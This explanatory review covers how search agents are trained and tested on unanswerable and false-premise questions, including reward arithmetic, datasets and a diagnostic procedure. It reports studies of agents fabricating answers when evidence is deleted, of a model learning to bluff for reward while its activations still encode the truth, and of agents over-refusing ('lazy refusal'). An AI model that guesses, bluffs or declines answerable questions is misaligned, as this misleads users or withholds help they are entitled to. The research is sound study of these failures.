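# Unanswerable and False-Premise Questions in the Data That Trains and Tests Search Agents

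## Background: how search agents are trained, and why some questions should have no answer

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries over several steps, reads the results and then gives a final answer. Developers usually train such agents on questions that all have answers. But some of the questions users ask have no answer in any source the agent can reach, and some assume something untrue. An agent trained only on answerable questions tends to guess in these cases, so some dataset builders now deliberately add unanswerable questions, for which no correct direct answer can be found with the agent's tools and sources, and false-premise questions, where the right response is to correct the assumption. The proportion is hard to get right, because the agent may go on guessing if there are too few of these questions and may start to decline questions it could have answered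 if there are too many.

### One search session

Search agents developed from a simpler method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software runs one search on the user's question and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes an answer. One search is often enough, but it fails on multi-hop questions, where a reader must find one fact before knowing what to look up next.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a full session for such a question: "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The agent first searches for information on the fragrance and retrieves a passage describing Curious as a perfume by Britney Spears for Elizabeth Arden. It then searches for Spears's birthplace and retrieves a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It runs a third search on McComb, which it did not strictly need, and correctly answers "McComb,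 Mississippi". A comparison model without a search tool misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

The session runs as a loop. The model writes text until it produces a marker that closes a search query. The software then pauses the model, runs the query, pastes in the top three passages and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches its limit of four actions. Jin and colleagues instructed their model to search as many times as it chose and to answer once it needed no more outside knowledge. The instructions don't cover what to do if the searches find nothing useful.

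Deleting every passage that gives Spears's birthplace would make this question unanswerable for an agent confined to that collection. If reworded as "In which Texas city was Britney Spears born?", it becomes a false-premise question, and a good response is that she was born in Mississippi.

### The usual training recipe

The training setup consists of multi-hop questions with reference answers, a fixed copy of Wikipedia to search, and a reward for answers that match the reference.

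Most of the questions come from a few public datasets. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for questions that need both, and collected 112,779. To answer their example, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the reader must first identify Thom Yorke, whom they call the "bridge entity". Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They generated its 192,606 questions from templates and structured facts in Wikidata, for example "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" For *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) chained existing one-step questions into longer ones of two to four steps, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

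All three teams tried to ensure that each of these questions has an answer. The HotpotQA crowdworkers had to mark the sentences that establish the answer. Ho and colleagues discarded ambiguous cases so that every question has exactly one answer. Trivedi and colleagues discarded any one-step question if none of five trained models could produce even part of the reference answer. These precautions are sensible for a test of multi-hop reasoning, but they also mean that an agent trained on these questions never sees one that it should stop trying to answer.

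Search-agent developers combine these sets in different ways. Jin and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and gave the agent a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Some teams begin with a cold start, which is supervised training on example search sessions before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 such sessions from a stronger model. Others, including Jin and colleagues, go straight to reinforcement learning.

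The reward depends only on the end of the session. In Jin and colleagues' version, the final answer earns credit only if it exactly matches the reference string. Liu and colleagues' baseline gives partial credit for overlapping characters and subtracts a point for a badly formatted response, while Zhang and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. In answerable-only training, every question has a reference answer and only matching it earns reward.

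Training does make agents better at finding answers. The 7-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues trained matched the reference answer on 43% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 30% for the same family of model with one-shot retrieval. On MuSiQue, which is harder, it matched 20%, and what it did on the other 80% matters a good deal to anyone relying on it. Liu and colleagues point out that a long chain of searches and reasoning is difficult for a user to check, which makes a wrong answer at the end harder to catch.

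### Eight attempts at one question

To see how the reward shapes behaviour one has to know how training uses it. A common method is group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt gets a score, and training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The size of the push is the attempt's *advantage*:

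advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt, and that every word of the attempt receives the same advantage. A good final answer therefore also reinforces the searches that led to it.

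Suppose an agent attempts the perfume question eight times, the group size that Liu and colleagues used. Two attempts end in the right answer, five in a wrong city, and one in "I don't know". A right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The average reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation of the eight rewards is 0.433.

| Final response | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
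|---|---|---|---|
| "McComb, Mississippi" | 2 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 |
| "Houston" or another wrong city | 5 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 |

The last two rows are identical, so training discourages both outcomes equally, even though one misleads the user and the other sends them to look elsewhere.

Over many questions, though, training favours guessing over answering "I don't know". "I don't know" always scores 0, which can never be above the average of a group whose scores are all 0 or 1, so its advantage is never positive. A guess also scores 0 when it is wrong, but it is sometimes right. Suppose the agent's searches have found nothing on a question, seven attempts end in "I don't know", and the eighth names a city from memory and happens to be right. The average is now 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the lucky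 guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven others gets −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because, according to the textbook, it enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. Here it gives the lone guess a larger advantage than either correct attempt received in the table.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. It also learns nothing when all eight succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their agent over the candidate questions before training and removed both kinds, which saves computing time. But questions the agent always fails are also the most natural place to teach it to say that it can't answer, and this kind of filter removes them before any reward for abstaining can have an effect.

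The same applies to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method that Jin and colleagues used for most of their experiments. PPO compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with a group average. If every miss gets a reward of 0, "I don't know" still earns no more than a wrong answer.

### Abstention and over-refusal

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. A flat "I don't know" is at one end. Hedged responses such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." are further along, and the survey classes them as partial abstention. For search agents, it is more useful to define abstention narrowly, as a final response that withholds a direct answer, such as "I don't know" or "the sources do not say". If a question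 asks for a city and the response hedges but still names one, that counts as a direct answer, and the grader should mark the city right or wrong.

Over-refusal is abstaining on a question the agent could have answered correctly, so it depends on the agent as well as the question. Wikipedia may well contain the answer to a four-step MuSiQue question, but if a small model limited to four actions never finds it, that model is right to abstain. The same response would be an over-refusal for a better model that could find the answer. Some cases are less clear. In the table above, the agent answered the perfume question correctly in two of eight attempts and said "I don't know" in one. Whether that abstention was a mistake depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, which a reward of 1 or 0 does not specify.

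Whoever chooses the training data therefore has to balance the risk of answering when the evidence is missing against the risk of over-refusal. Training only on answerable questions discourages only over-refusal. If seven of eight attempts at a question succeed and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of −2.65, a severe penalty that is deserved on that question. But this training doesn't discourage guessing on unanswerable questions, because the training set contains none. Liu and colleagues compared a model before and after training of this kind and found that it admitted ignorance far less often afterwards.

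Rewarding the agent for abstaining carries the opposite risk. Zhang and colleagues observe that writing a refusal is much easier than searching in several steps, so a model that can earn reward for either drifts towards what they call "lazy refusal". Liu and colleagues saw the same problem when they gave half a point for "I don't know" in groups of attempts where none was correct. The model began abstaining on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than it did under the ordinary reward.

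### Unanswerable items before search agents

The idea of including questions without answers predates search agents and comes from reading comprehension, where a system gets a paragraph and a question and must pick out the words that answer it. Early datasets guaranteed that the text contained the answer. When collection produced unanswerable questions, builders tended to discard them. For example, about 9.5% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote for NewsQA had no answer in the article, and the final release excludes them.

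Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that guaranteeing an answer in the text was itself a flaw, because a system could choose the phrase that looked most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. For SQuAD 2.0, their new version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, they paid crowdworkers to write over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph appears to answer but does not. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whales, which the paragraph mentions but does not name. The decoy is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which appears a few words later. Systems earned full marks for abstaining on such questions and zero for any other response. The best system they tested scored 66.3 out of 100, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. About half of the systems' wrong answers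 on unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoy the crowdworker intended.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* (2019) from real, anonymised Google queries instead of questions written to be unanswerable. Annotators saw a Wikipedia page from the top five search results for each query and marked "null" if the page held no answer. The share of null items therefore depended on what people had asked and on imperfect search. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset, and found that they lacked answers for very different reasons. Some were ill-defined or rested on a false premise, but others were ordinary factual questions that had been paired with the wrong page and could be answered elsewhere on the web.

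MuSiQue applied the idea to multi-hop questions. Trivedi and colleagues gave each of their 24,814 questions an unanswerable version with the same wording, in which the answer to one step appeared in none of the 20 paragraphs supplied. A system earned credit for a pair only if it correctly judged whether each version was answerable, so a system that always answered or always abstained scored zero. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tested questions without supplying any paragraphs. Its dataset, SelfAware, contains questions that three analysts all judged unanswerable, collected from sites such as Quora, along with answerable questions of similar meaning.

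| Dataset | Unanswerable items | All items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, training | 43,498 | 130,319 | 33% |
| SQuAD 2.0, development | 5,945 | 11,873 | 50% |
| SQuAD 2.0, test | 4,332 | 8,862 | 49% |
| MuSiQue, full version | 24,814 | 49,628 | 50% |
| SelfAware | 1,032 | 3,369 | 31% |

These figures are weak precedents for mixing training data today, because neither team was looking for the share of unanswerable questions that best teaches a model when to abstain. SQuAD 2.0's test set is evenly split because Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped the articles for which they had no unanswerable questions, and MuSiQue's even split follows from its pairing of answerable and unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues did notice a hint that the share matters. Their systems did slightly better when they tuned the cut-off for abstaining on separate data than when they took the model's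 most probable output, and they suggested that the different proportions of unanswerable questions in training and testing might be the reason.

The older unanswerable questions also cannot be reused unchanged for search agents. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, "unanswerable" means that the supplied paragraphs lack the answer. A search agent can look elsewhere, and it would find an answer to many of those questions.

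## What training on answerable questions alone does to abstention

If training never rewards "I don't know" more than a guess, agents should learn to abstain less. Several teams have measured this and found that they do, often until abstention almost disappears. It is harder to tell how much of the lost abstention was worth keeping, because an agent that has learned to find more answers has less reason to abstain.

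### Before and after on ordinary questions

In *BAPO*, Liu and colleagues tested two versions of one model on 80 multi-hop questions. The first was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The second was ReSearch, a search agent that another team had trained from that model with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Twenty questions came from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a hand-written set of hard two-step questions. The prompt told both versions to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question.

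Abstention fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rose from 41.25% to 51.25%. Precision, the share correct among the questions the agent attempted, rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%. With so few questions the counts behind these percentages are easier to read:

| Response | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 41 | +8 |
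| Wrong | 32 | 36 | +4 |
| "I don't know" | 15 | 3 | −12 |

(Three out of 80 is 3.75%, so the published 3.65% is probably a slip.)

The original model attempted 65 questions and the trained agent attempted 77, and each got about half of its attempts right. A user who believes every answer therefore gets eight more correct answers from the trained agent, but also four more wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues used larger test sets but did not measure the untrained model. As baselines for their method, they trained agents on answerable questions with no reward for abstaining. These agents abstained on 0.2% to 1.7% of questions and answered 44% to 52% incorrectly. Reinforcement learning may not be the only training stage that reduces abstention. Their model already abstained on 0.0% of questions after a cold start on example sessions that contained no refusals, before any reinforcement learning.

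### Could the drop be deserved?

Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that abstention fell, but not whether the drop was mostly an improvement. It was if the eight extra right answers in the BAPO counts came from questions that the original model had declined, since declining those eight would now be over-refusal. But the totals are equally consistent with the eight coming from questions that the original model attempted and got wrong, while the trained agent guessed badly on the ones it used to decline.

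A cleaner test is to remove the answer, so that better searching can't help. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) did this in *EchoSpec* with 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known passage that states the answer. Their agents searched Wikipedia under the same limits as Jin and colleagues' agent. To make the deleted version of each question, the team hid the key passage, repeatedly searched for and hid related passages that also gave the answer, and discarded any question whose answer kept turning up. If an agent abstains less after training only because it has become better at searching, it should abstain on these questions about as often as it did before.

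It doesn't. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Jin and colleagues' match-only recipe and repeated the run with three random seeds. Within 100 training steps, abstention on deleted-evidence questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. They also compared three base models, with a single match-only run for each:

| Base model | Abstention with evidence deleted, before training | After match-only training |
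|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 2.8% |

The Llama model hardly abstained to begin with, so training had little to remove.

Some of the trained agents probably answer some questions from memory, but correct answers from memory can't justify the full drop in abstention. The released Search-R1 agent answers only about 26% of these questions correctly when the evidence is in place, while abstention fell by at least 33 points when it was missing. In one case where the evidence had been deleted, about the childhood nickname of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, the match-only agent made up a plausible nickname.

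Studies of models without search found similar effects. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that training on answerable maths problems could cut refusals of unanswerable ones by more than 80%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Supervised training and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following tasks that a program can grade, made abstention worse. Comparing checkpoints isolates the effect of that stage, whereas comparing an original model with a finished agent combines the effects of every stage.

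Extra ability therefore can't explain the drop in abstention on questions with no findable answer, but it explains some of the drop on ordinary questions. Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much. Liu and colleagues found that a match-only agent, judged by the best of five attempts, failed on 76.7% of the questions that their abstention-trained 7-billion-parameter agent declined. In a similar comparison, Yang and colleagues found that Search-R1 was wrong on 77.9% of the questions their own agent declined and 56.4% of those their agent answered. In both comparisons, the match-only agent could correctly answer a little under a quarter of the declined questions, and abstaining on the rest avoided an error. But these abstentions came from specially trained agents, and the original model's may have been less well chosen.

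### The original abstention was poorly aimed

The models chose badly when to abstain. Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact. A model that declines nearly half of the questions when the evidence is deleted therefore still declines around 40% when it is intact. Most of that model's abstentions have little to do with whether the collection contains the answer.

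The agent's weakness explains part of this. Deleting a passage makes no difference to an agent that would never have found it, and Qwen2.5-7B got only about 18% of the intact questions right. But if it had found the evidence for just those 18% and answered only those questions, it would have abstained on 82% of the intact questions and on all of the questions whose passages were deleted, a gap of 18 points. The measured gap is at most about half that.

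The gap between abstention rates on deleted and intact questions is therefore a better target for the added questions than a return to 47%, which a builder could reach by teaching the agent to decline questions more or less at random. Training can widen this gap. The Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained with their full method abstained on 52.5% of deleted questions and 25.0% of intact ones.

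How often a trained agent abstains also depends on its prompt. With its own prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of deleted questions. With a prompt that permits abstention, it abstained on 36.6%, so training had not erased the behaviour. But it also abstained on 30.2% of the intact questions, so the permission didn't make it better at choosing when to abstain. When Yang and colleagues included the permission in the prompt during match-only training, abstention on deleted questions still fell to 1.4%. A likely explanation is that training suppresses abstention most strongly under the prompt it uses. A line such as "say so if you don't know" would then be least effective in the training prompt, which is where a developer would want to put it.

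### Models that notice the problem and answer anyway

An agent might fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that the answer is missing, or because it detects this and answers anyway. The second fault should be easier to correct with training data. The best evidence on which fault is occurring comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models maths problems from Song and colleagues' collection, many of them with a necessary condition removed or blurred. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and offered "I don't know" as a response. On 284 hand-checked unanswerable problems, the models abstained between 17% and 54% of the time. When they failed to abstain, they either invented the missing condition and gave an answer, as when one model made up a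 $9.99 handling charge, or kept reasoning until they hit the length limit, in some cases after writing that the problem lacked information. The second failure was more common, at least in the three models with a published breakdown. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 21% of responses were correct abstentions, 25% were invented answers and 54% hit the length limit.

The team then interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that later hit the length limit, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. With many interruptions, this could happen by chance, so the team also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and they often gave the right reason. But that question presupposes that the problem is unanswerable, so a right reason is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had already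 recognized this.

Their better evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The team trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, using 2,000 pairs. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and passed 80% for most models by the end. This rise suggests the probes weren't only picking up odd wording in the edited problems, since they would then probably have done nearly as well at the start, though some of the rise may come from averaging over more text. When a probe flagged a problem as unanswerable, the software inserted a reminder to stop and not to assume missing values. With these reminders, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abstained on 74% of unanswerable problems, up from 21%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

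"Knowingly" is still a strong word for this, because the models' confidence in "I don't know" was lower in the failed cases than in the successful ones. Some of them may have detected only weakly that they couldn't answer. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after training. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to doing so by comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

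In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) followed a model through training. The model had to judge whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules, and it received a fixed reward for claiming that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. Where this earned more reward than attempting a checkable refutation, the model learned to bluff. A probe fitted before training could still read the correct verdict from the bluffing model's activations. A model's outward confidence is a poorer guide to the correct answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that match-only training on maths raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that the model was overconfident even when its answers were wrong.

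None of these experiments involved search, and their results may not carry over fully to it. A model can spot a missing condition by reading the maths problem, whereas a search agent can only infer that a passage is missing when its searches find nothing useful, which also happens when it searches badly. The narrow gap that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that search agents often can't tell these two cases apart. Their training data probably has to teach them to recognise missing evidence as well as to act on it.

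### Running the diagnosis on an agent

Before changing the training data, a developer can test which of these problems an agent has. This requires only some questions and a searchable collection that the developer controls.

1. **Save a checkpoint from each stage**: the original model, the model after any cold start, and the agent after reinforcement learning. Give all of them the same search tool and limits. Search access lowers abstention by itself, by 12.8% on average in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), so comparing an original model without search to an agent with it would blame training for the tool's effect.

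2. **Build matched pairs.** Take questions that the agent hasn't trained on and whose answer passages are known, and run each with its evidence intact and deleted. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses the same design in multiple-choice form: each question appears once with the right option and once with only wrong ones, and each model answers both versions three times. Eighty questions are too few. At an abstention rate near 40%, the margin of error is about 11 points with 80 questions, 4 with 500 and 3 with 1,000, and the gap to be detected may be only 5 to 10 points.

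3. **Use two prompts**, the one the agent will run with and one that explicitly permits abstention.

4. **Check for memory.** Ask the same questions with search switched off, several times each, and set aside those the agent gets right. Deleting a passage doesn't make a question unanswerable for a model that already has the fact.

5. **Sort the responses into four groups**: right, wrong, abstained and unfinished. The last group can be large. When Yang and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' released agent on 507 deleted questions, it never abstained, but it gave a wrong answer on only 26.8%. On 59.6% it asked for a fifth search when the limit was four, and on the rest it ran out of length. That agent has trouble stopping, which isn't the same fault as guessing.

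6. **Follow the original model's abstentions.** List the intact questions that it declined and look at what the trained agent did with each one. Those it now gets right are the deserved part of the drop, and those it now gets wrong are the damage. This is the breakdown that the BAPO totals can't provide, and it costs nothing extra once the other runs are done.

If abstention on deleted questions drops sharply between the last two checkpoints, the reinforcement-learning questions or their reward need changing. If it was already near zero after the cold start, the example sessions need attention first, because reinforcement learning can only reward abstentions that the agent sometimes produces. If the agent abstains often in both conditions, more unanswerable questions could easily make things worse. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned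 to abstain. The model correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

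## Choosing which kinds of question to include and what response to reward

Deleting the passages that answer a question makes it unanswerable, but the questions people really ask can fail for other reasons. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) examined 100 items from Natural Questions that all five annotators had marked as having no answer on the page. Two of the team agreed that 30 of them assumed something the page did not support, such as "what is the stock symbol for mars candy". Nine depended on context the system lacked ("what kind of vw jetta do i have"), six came with the wrong page, and eight were answerable. "I don't know" is a poor response to most of these. The agent should tell the person asking about Mars that the company has no stock symbol, and it should search again when a question came with the wrong page.

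### Five kinds of question

For a search agent, it makes sense to sort questions by the response that would help the user most.

| Kind | Example | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "Who will be president of the United States in 2050?" | Abstain and say that nobody can know yet |
| The question assumes something false | "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" | Correct the premise: he was not allowed to play |
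| The question is underspecified | "Who was playing when the shooting started?" | Ask which shooting, or answer for each likely reading |
| The answer exists outside the agent's sources | "Where was Britney Spears born?", with every passage that says so deleted | Say what the agent searched for and did not find |
| The answer is in the sources but this agent misses it | A four-step MuSiQue question with all its passages in place | Keep searching, and report the failure only when the limit is near |

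Questions that nobody can answer, such as those about the distant future, are easy to write, but a model can often recognise them from the wording alone, so they teach it little about judging evidence. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions but almost never on medical questions with the patient's details removed. A builder who relies on questions about the distant future will probably improve abstention mostly where models already do it well.

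Questions whose answers lie outside the agent's sources are more useful. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) calls them out-of-database requests and takes them from a news database that the tested system can't search. For these questions, the agent should report the limits of its search without claiming that no answer exists, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

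An agent often can't tell whether a passage is missing or its search was bad, so its report should be true in both cases, for example "I searched for her birthplace and found no passage that gives it." An instruction to keep searching therefore applies to what the agent does before its final response. The trainer knows when the answer was there, and can then reward finding it more than honestly reporting failure.

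*FALCA* (2026) puts this into practice with a prompt that instructs a second agent to attack the main agent's proposed answer. If the proposal is "not found", the second agent must search hard for a single counterexample, and a lack of results is not enough to accept the proposal. A rule like this needs a search limit, or the agent will never finish an unanswerable question.

The kinds of question also overlap. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* lists "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" under unknown answers in its test set, OverSearchQA, although "won" assumes that the tournament has taken place. It lists "Where is the star of bethlehem located?" under false premises, although its reference response is that there is no agreed answer. A grader that required one fixed response per category could mark down a good response to either question. It is safer to write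 a target response for each question and use the category only for counting.

### A false premise leaves something to find

The Djokovic question comes from FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built in *FreshLLMs* to test knowledge of current events. A search can turn up reports that his vaccination status kept him out of the tournament. These reports directly contradict the premise, and the agent can cite them. The agent has no comparable evidence to cite for the deleted birthplace, because no passage in the collection states that it is missing.

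A false-premise question is closer to an ordinary question than to an unanswerable one because it has a specific correct response that a grader can check. Vu and colleagues had their question writers briefly explain what was wrong with each premise, and they gave credit only to responses that pointed out the problem. A trainer could use such explanations as reference answers.

Practice on false-premise questions may not carry over to questions whose evidence has been deleted, or vice versa. An agent trained only on false premises could learn to look for contradictions but still guess when it finds none. If it were trained only on deleted evidence, it could learn to give up without checking the premise.

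An agent won't always find evidence against a false premise, though, because texts rarely state negative facts, as Kim and colleagues point out. There may be no page stating that the company Mars has no stock symbol, only one stating that it is not publicly traded, so the agent must draw the conclusion itself. If it finds neither, it can only say that it could not verify the premise, which is the wording Kim and colleagues used for a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. A reward scheme should distinguish "this is false" from "I could not confirm this", or the agent will learn to deny any premise it fails to confirm.

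OverSearchQA found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for its unanswerable questions, depending on the model, contained any sign that the question was flawed or had no answer. The six models tested abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the evidence they retrieved contained such signs, compared with 16% to 20% when all of it pointed towards an answer. Some of this gap may arise because questions with openly sceptical sources are easier. Adding ten artificial documents per question that indicated the problem raised average abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search engine ranked them too low.

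Kim and colleagues showed five raters alternative responses to 100 questions with failed assumptions. The raters preferred a response that named the failed assumption to a bare "This question is unanswerable". They also preferred it to a refusal padded with a random sentence on the same topic, so length alone doesn't explain the preference.

### Answerability depends on the agent's tools

Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for abstaining: the query has no answer, the model isn't confident in its answer, or a response would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. For a search agent, whether a query has an answer also depends on the available sources and tools, so changing them can make an answerable question unanswerable, or the reverse.

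Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, which fell on either side of their models' training cutoffs, and marked a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed in between. This is reasonable for a model that relies on memory, but an agent with live search can look up the new answer, so rewarding it for abstaining on these questions would train over-refusal. The OverSearchQA team left out this category because their models could search. They also removed "When did JJ die in Outerbanks?", which had been labeled "unanswerable" because the television character was still alive at the time.

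An agent on the live web can answer the FreshQA question "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?", but an agent confined to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, such as the one Jin and colleagues used, can find only an old winner. Its best response is to give that winner with the date and say that its sources end in 2018. If the reference answer is the 2018 winner and the grader ignores dates, the agent learns to present stale facts as current ones.

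A label such as "unanswerable" depends on the document collection, its date and the search limits, so a dataset builder should store all three with the question. Some labels also become wrong as the world changes. Vu and colleagues note that "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" stops being a false-premise question if he remarries.

Reading a question is often not enough to label it answerable or unanswerable. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which covers agents that take actions as well as those that answer questions, notes that the reason to abstain may appear only once the agent uses its tools. For a search agent, this is a reason to include questions that look normal until the search results come back. If every unanswerable question sounds odd, the agent can learn to spot odd wording instead of judging whether the results support an answer.

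### Tiger eggs and the capital of Georgia

OverSearchQA classifies "How many eggs do tigers lay?" as a false-premise question and pairs it with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" But "none" is a true answer to the question about eggs, whereas any round of the tournament would be a wrong answer to the Djokovic question.

OverSearchQA instructs its judge model to accept a plain refusal or a correction, and to reject a response that answers the question as written without comment. For a question such as "How many eggs does a tiger lay?", "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that" passes under those instructions and a bare "none" probably fails. Training should favor "none", because it is true and the refusal withholds a fact that the agent could easily look up. A simple remedy is to treat the question as answerable, with the reference answer "none, because tigers give birth to live young",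 and to accept either half of that answer. Any number above zero is then wrong, and "I don't know" is an over-refusal.

OverSearchQA includes "What is the capital of Georgia?" as an underspecified question and pairs it with the answerable "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" An agent could ask which Georgia the user means, but "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state" is quick to read and saves the user a reply. Under the judge instructions in both OverSearchQA and AbstentionBench, such a response can count as abstention, even though it withholds nothing. A builder who wants to measure abstention should count it separately, as a conditional answer.

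There is no settled practice for choosing which kinds of question to include or what response to reward. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded the time-dependent questions of an earlier dataset, SituatedQA, because these usually have several answers rather than none. But they kept its geographic questions, which omit details such as the country, and marked those "should abstain". A question can fit both descriptions. For example, one about Georgia could have several answers because it omits whether it means the country or the US state.

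Giving every answer works only when a question has few readings. "Who was playing when the shooting started?" has far too many, so the agent should ask for clarification. Llama-3.2-3B did so when it had no search tool. With one search, it named Damageplan, a band that was on stage during a 2004 nightclub shooting in Ohio. The search had found one event that fitted the question, and the model answered without asking whether the user meant that one.

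*InteractComp* (2025) deliberately uses ambiguous questions, each with a correct answer and a more popular alternative that shares some of the same attributes. The agent can search, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who has the missing details. Training an agent to ask good questions probably requires a similar simulated user, because if the session ends as soon as the agent asks, the trainer can judge whether the question sounds sensible but not whether the reply would have helped.

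### Ranking asking, conditioning and abstaining

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single "I don't know" with a ranking of responses. Its method, ACA-RL, trains models on maths and logic problems that lack a necessary condition. In one problem, a contestant answers all ten questions and scores 29, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones, and the solver must work out how many answers were right. The original version gave 5 points for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one, so the answer was 7. The edited version omits both point values. The table shows illustrative responses to the edited version, with the method's training rewards and test scores.

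| Behaviour | Illustrative response | Reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | "How many points is each right or wrong answer worth?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers conditionally | "(29 + 10b) ÷ (a + b), if a right answer earns a points and a wrong one costs b" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information" | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 5 points and a deduction of 2, the answer is 7" | −0.3 | 25 |
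| Guesses silently | "7" | −1.0 | 0 |

The team removed conditions from about 30% of the training problems and left the rest answerable. They compared ACA-RL with answerable-only training and with a method that uses the same altered problems but rewards only "I don't know" on them. The test was a set of 274 problems checked by people, on which the three methods scored as follows:

| Base model | Answerable-only | Rewarding only "I don't know" | ACA-RL |
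|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

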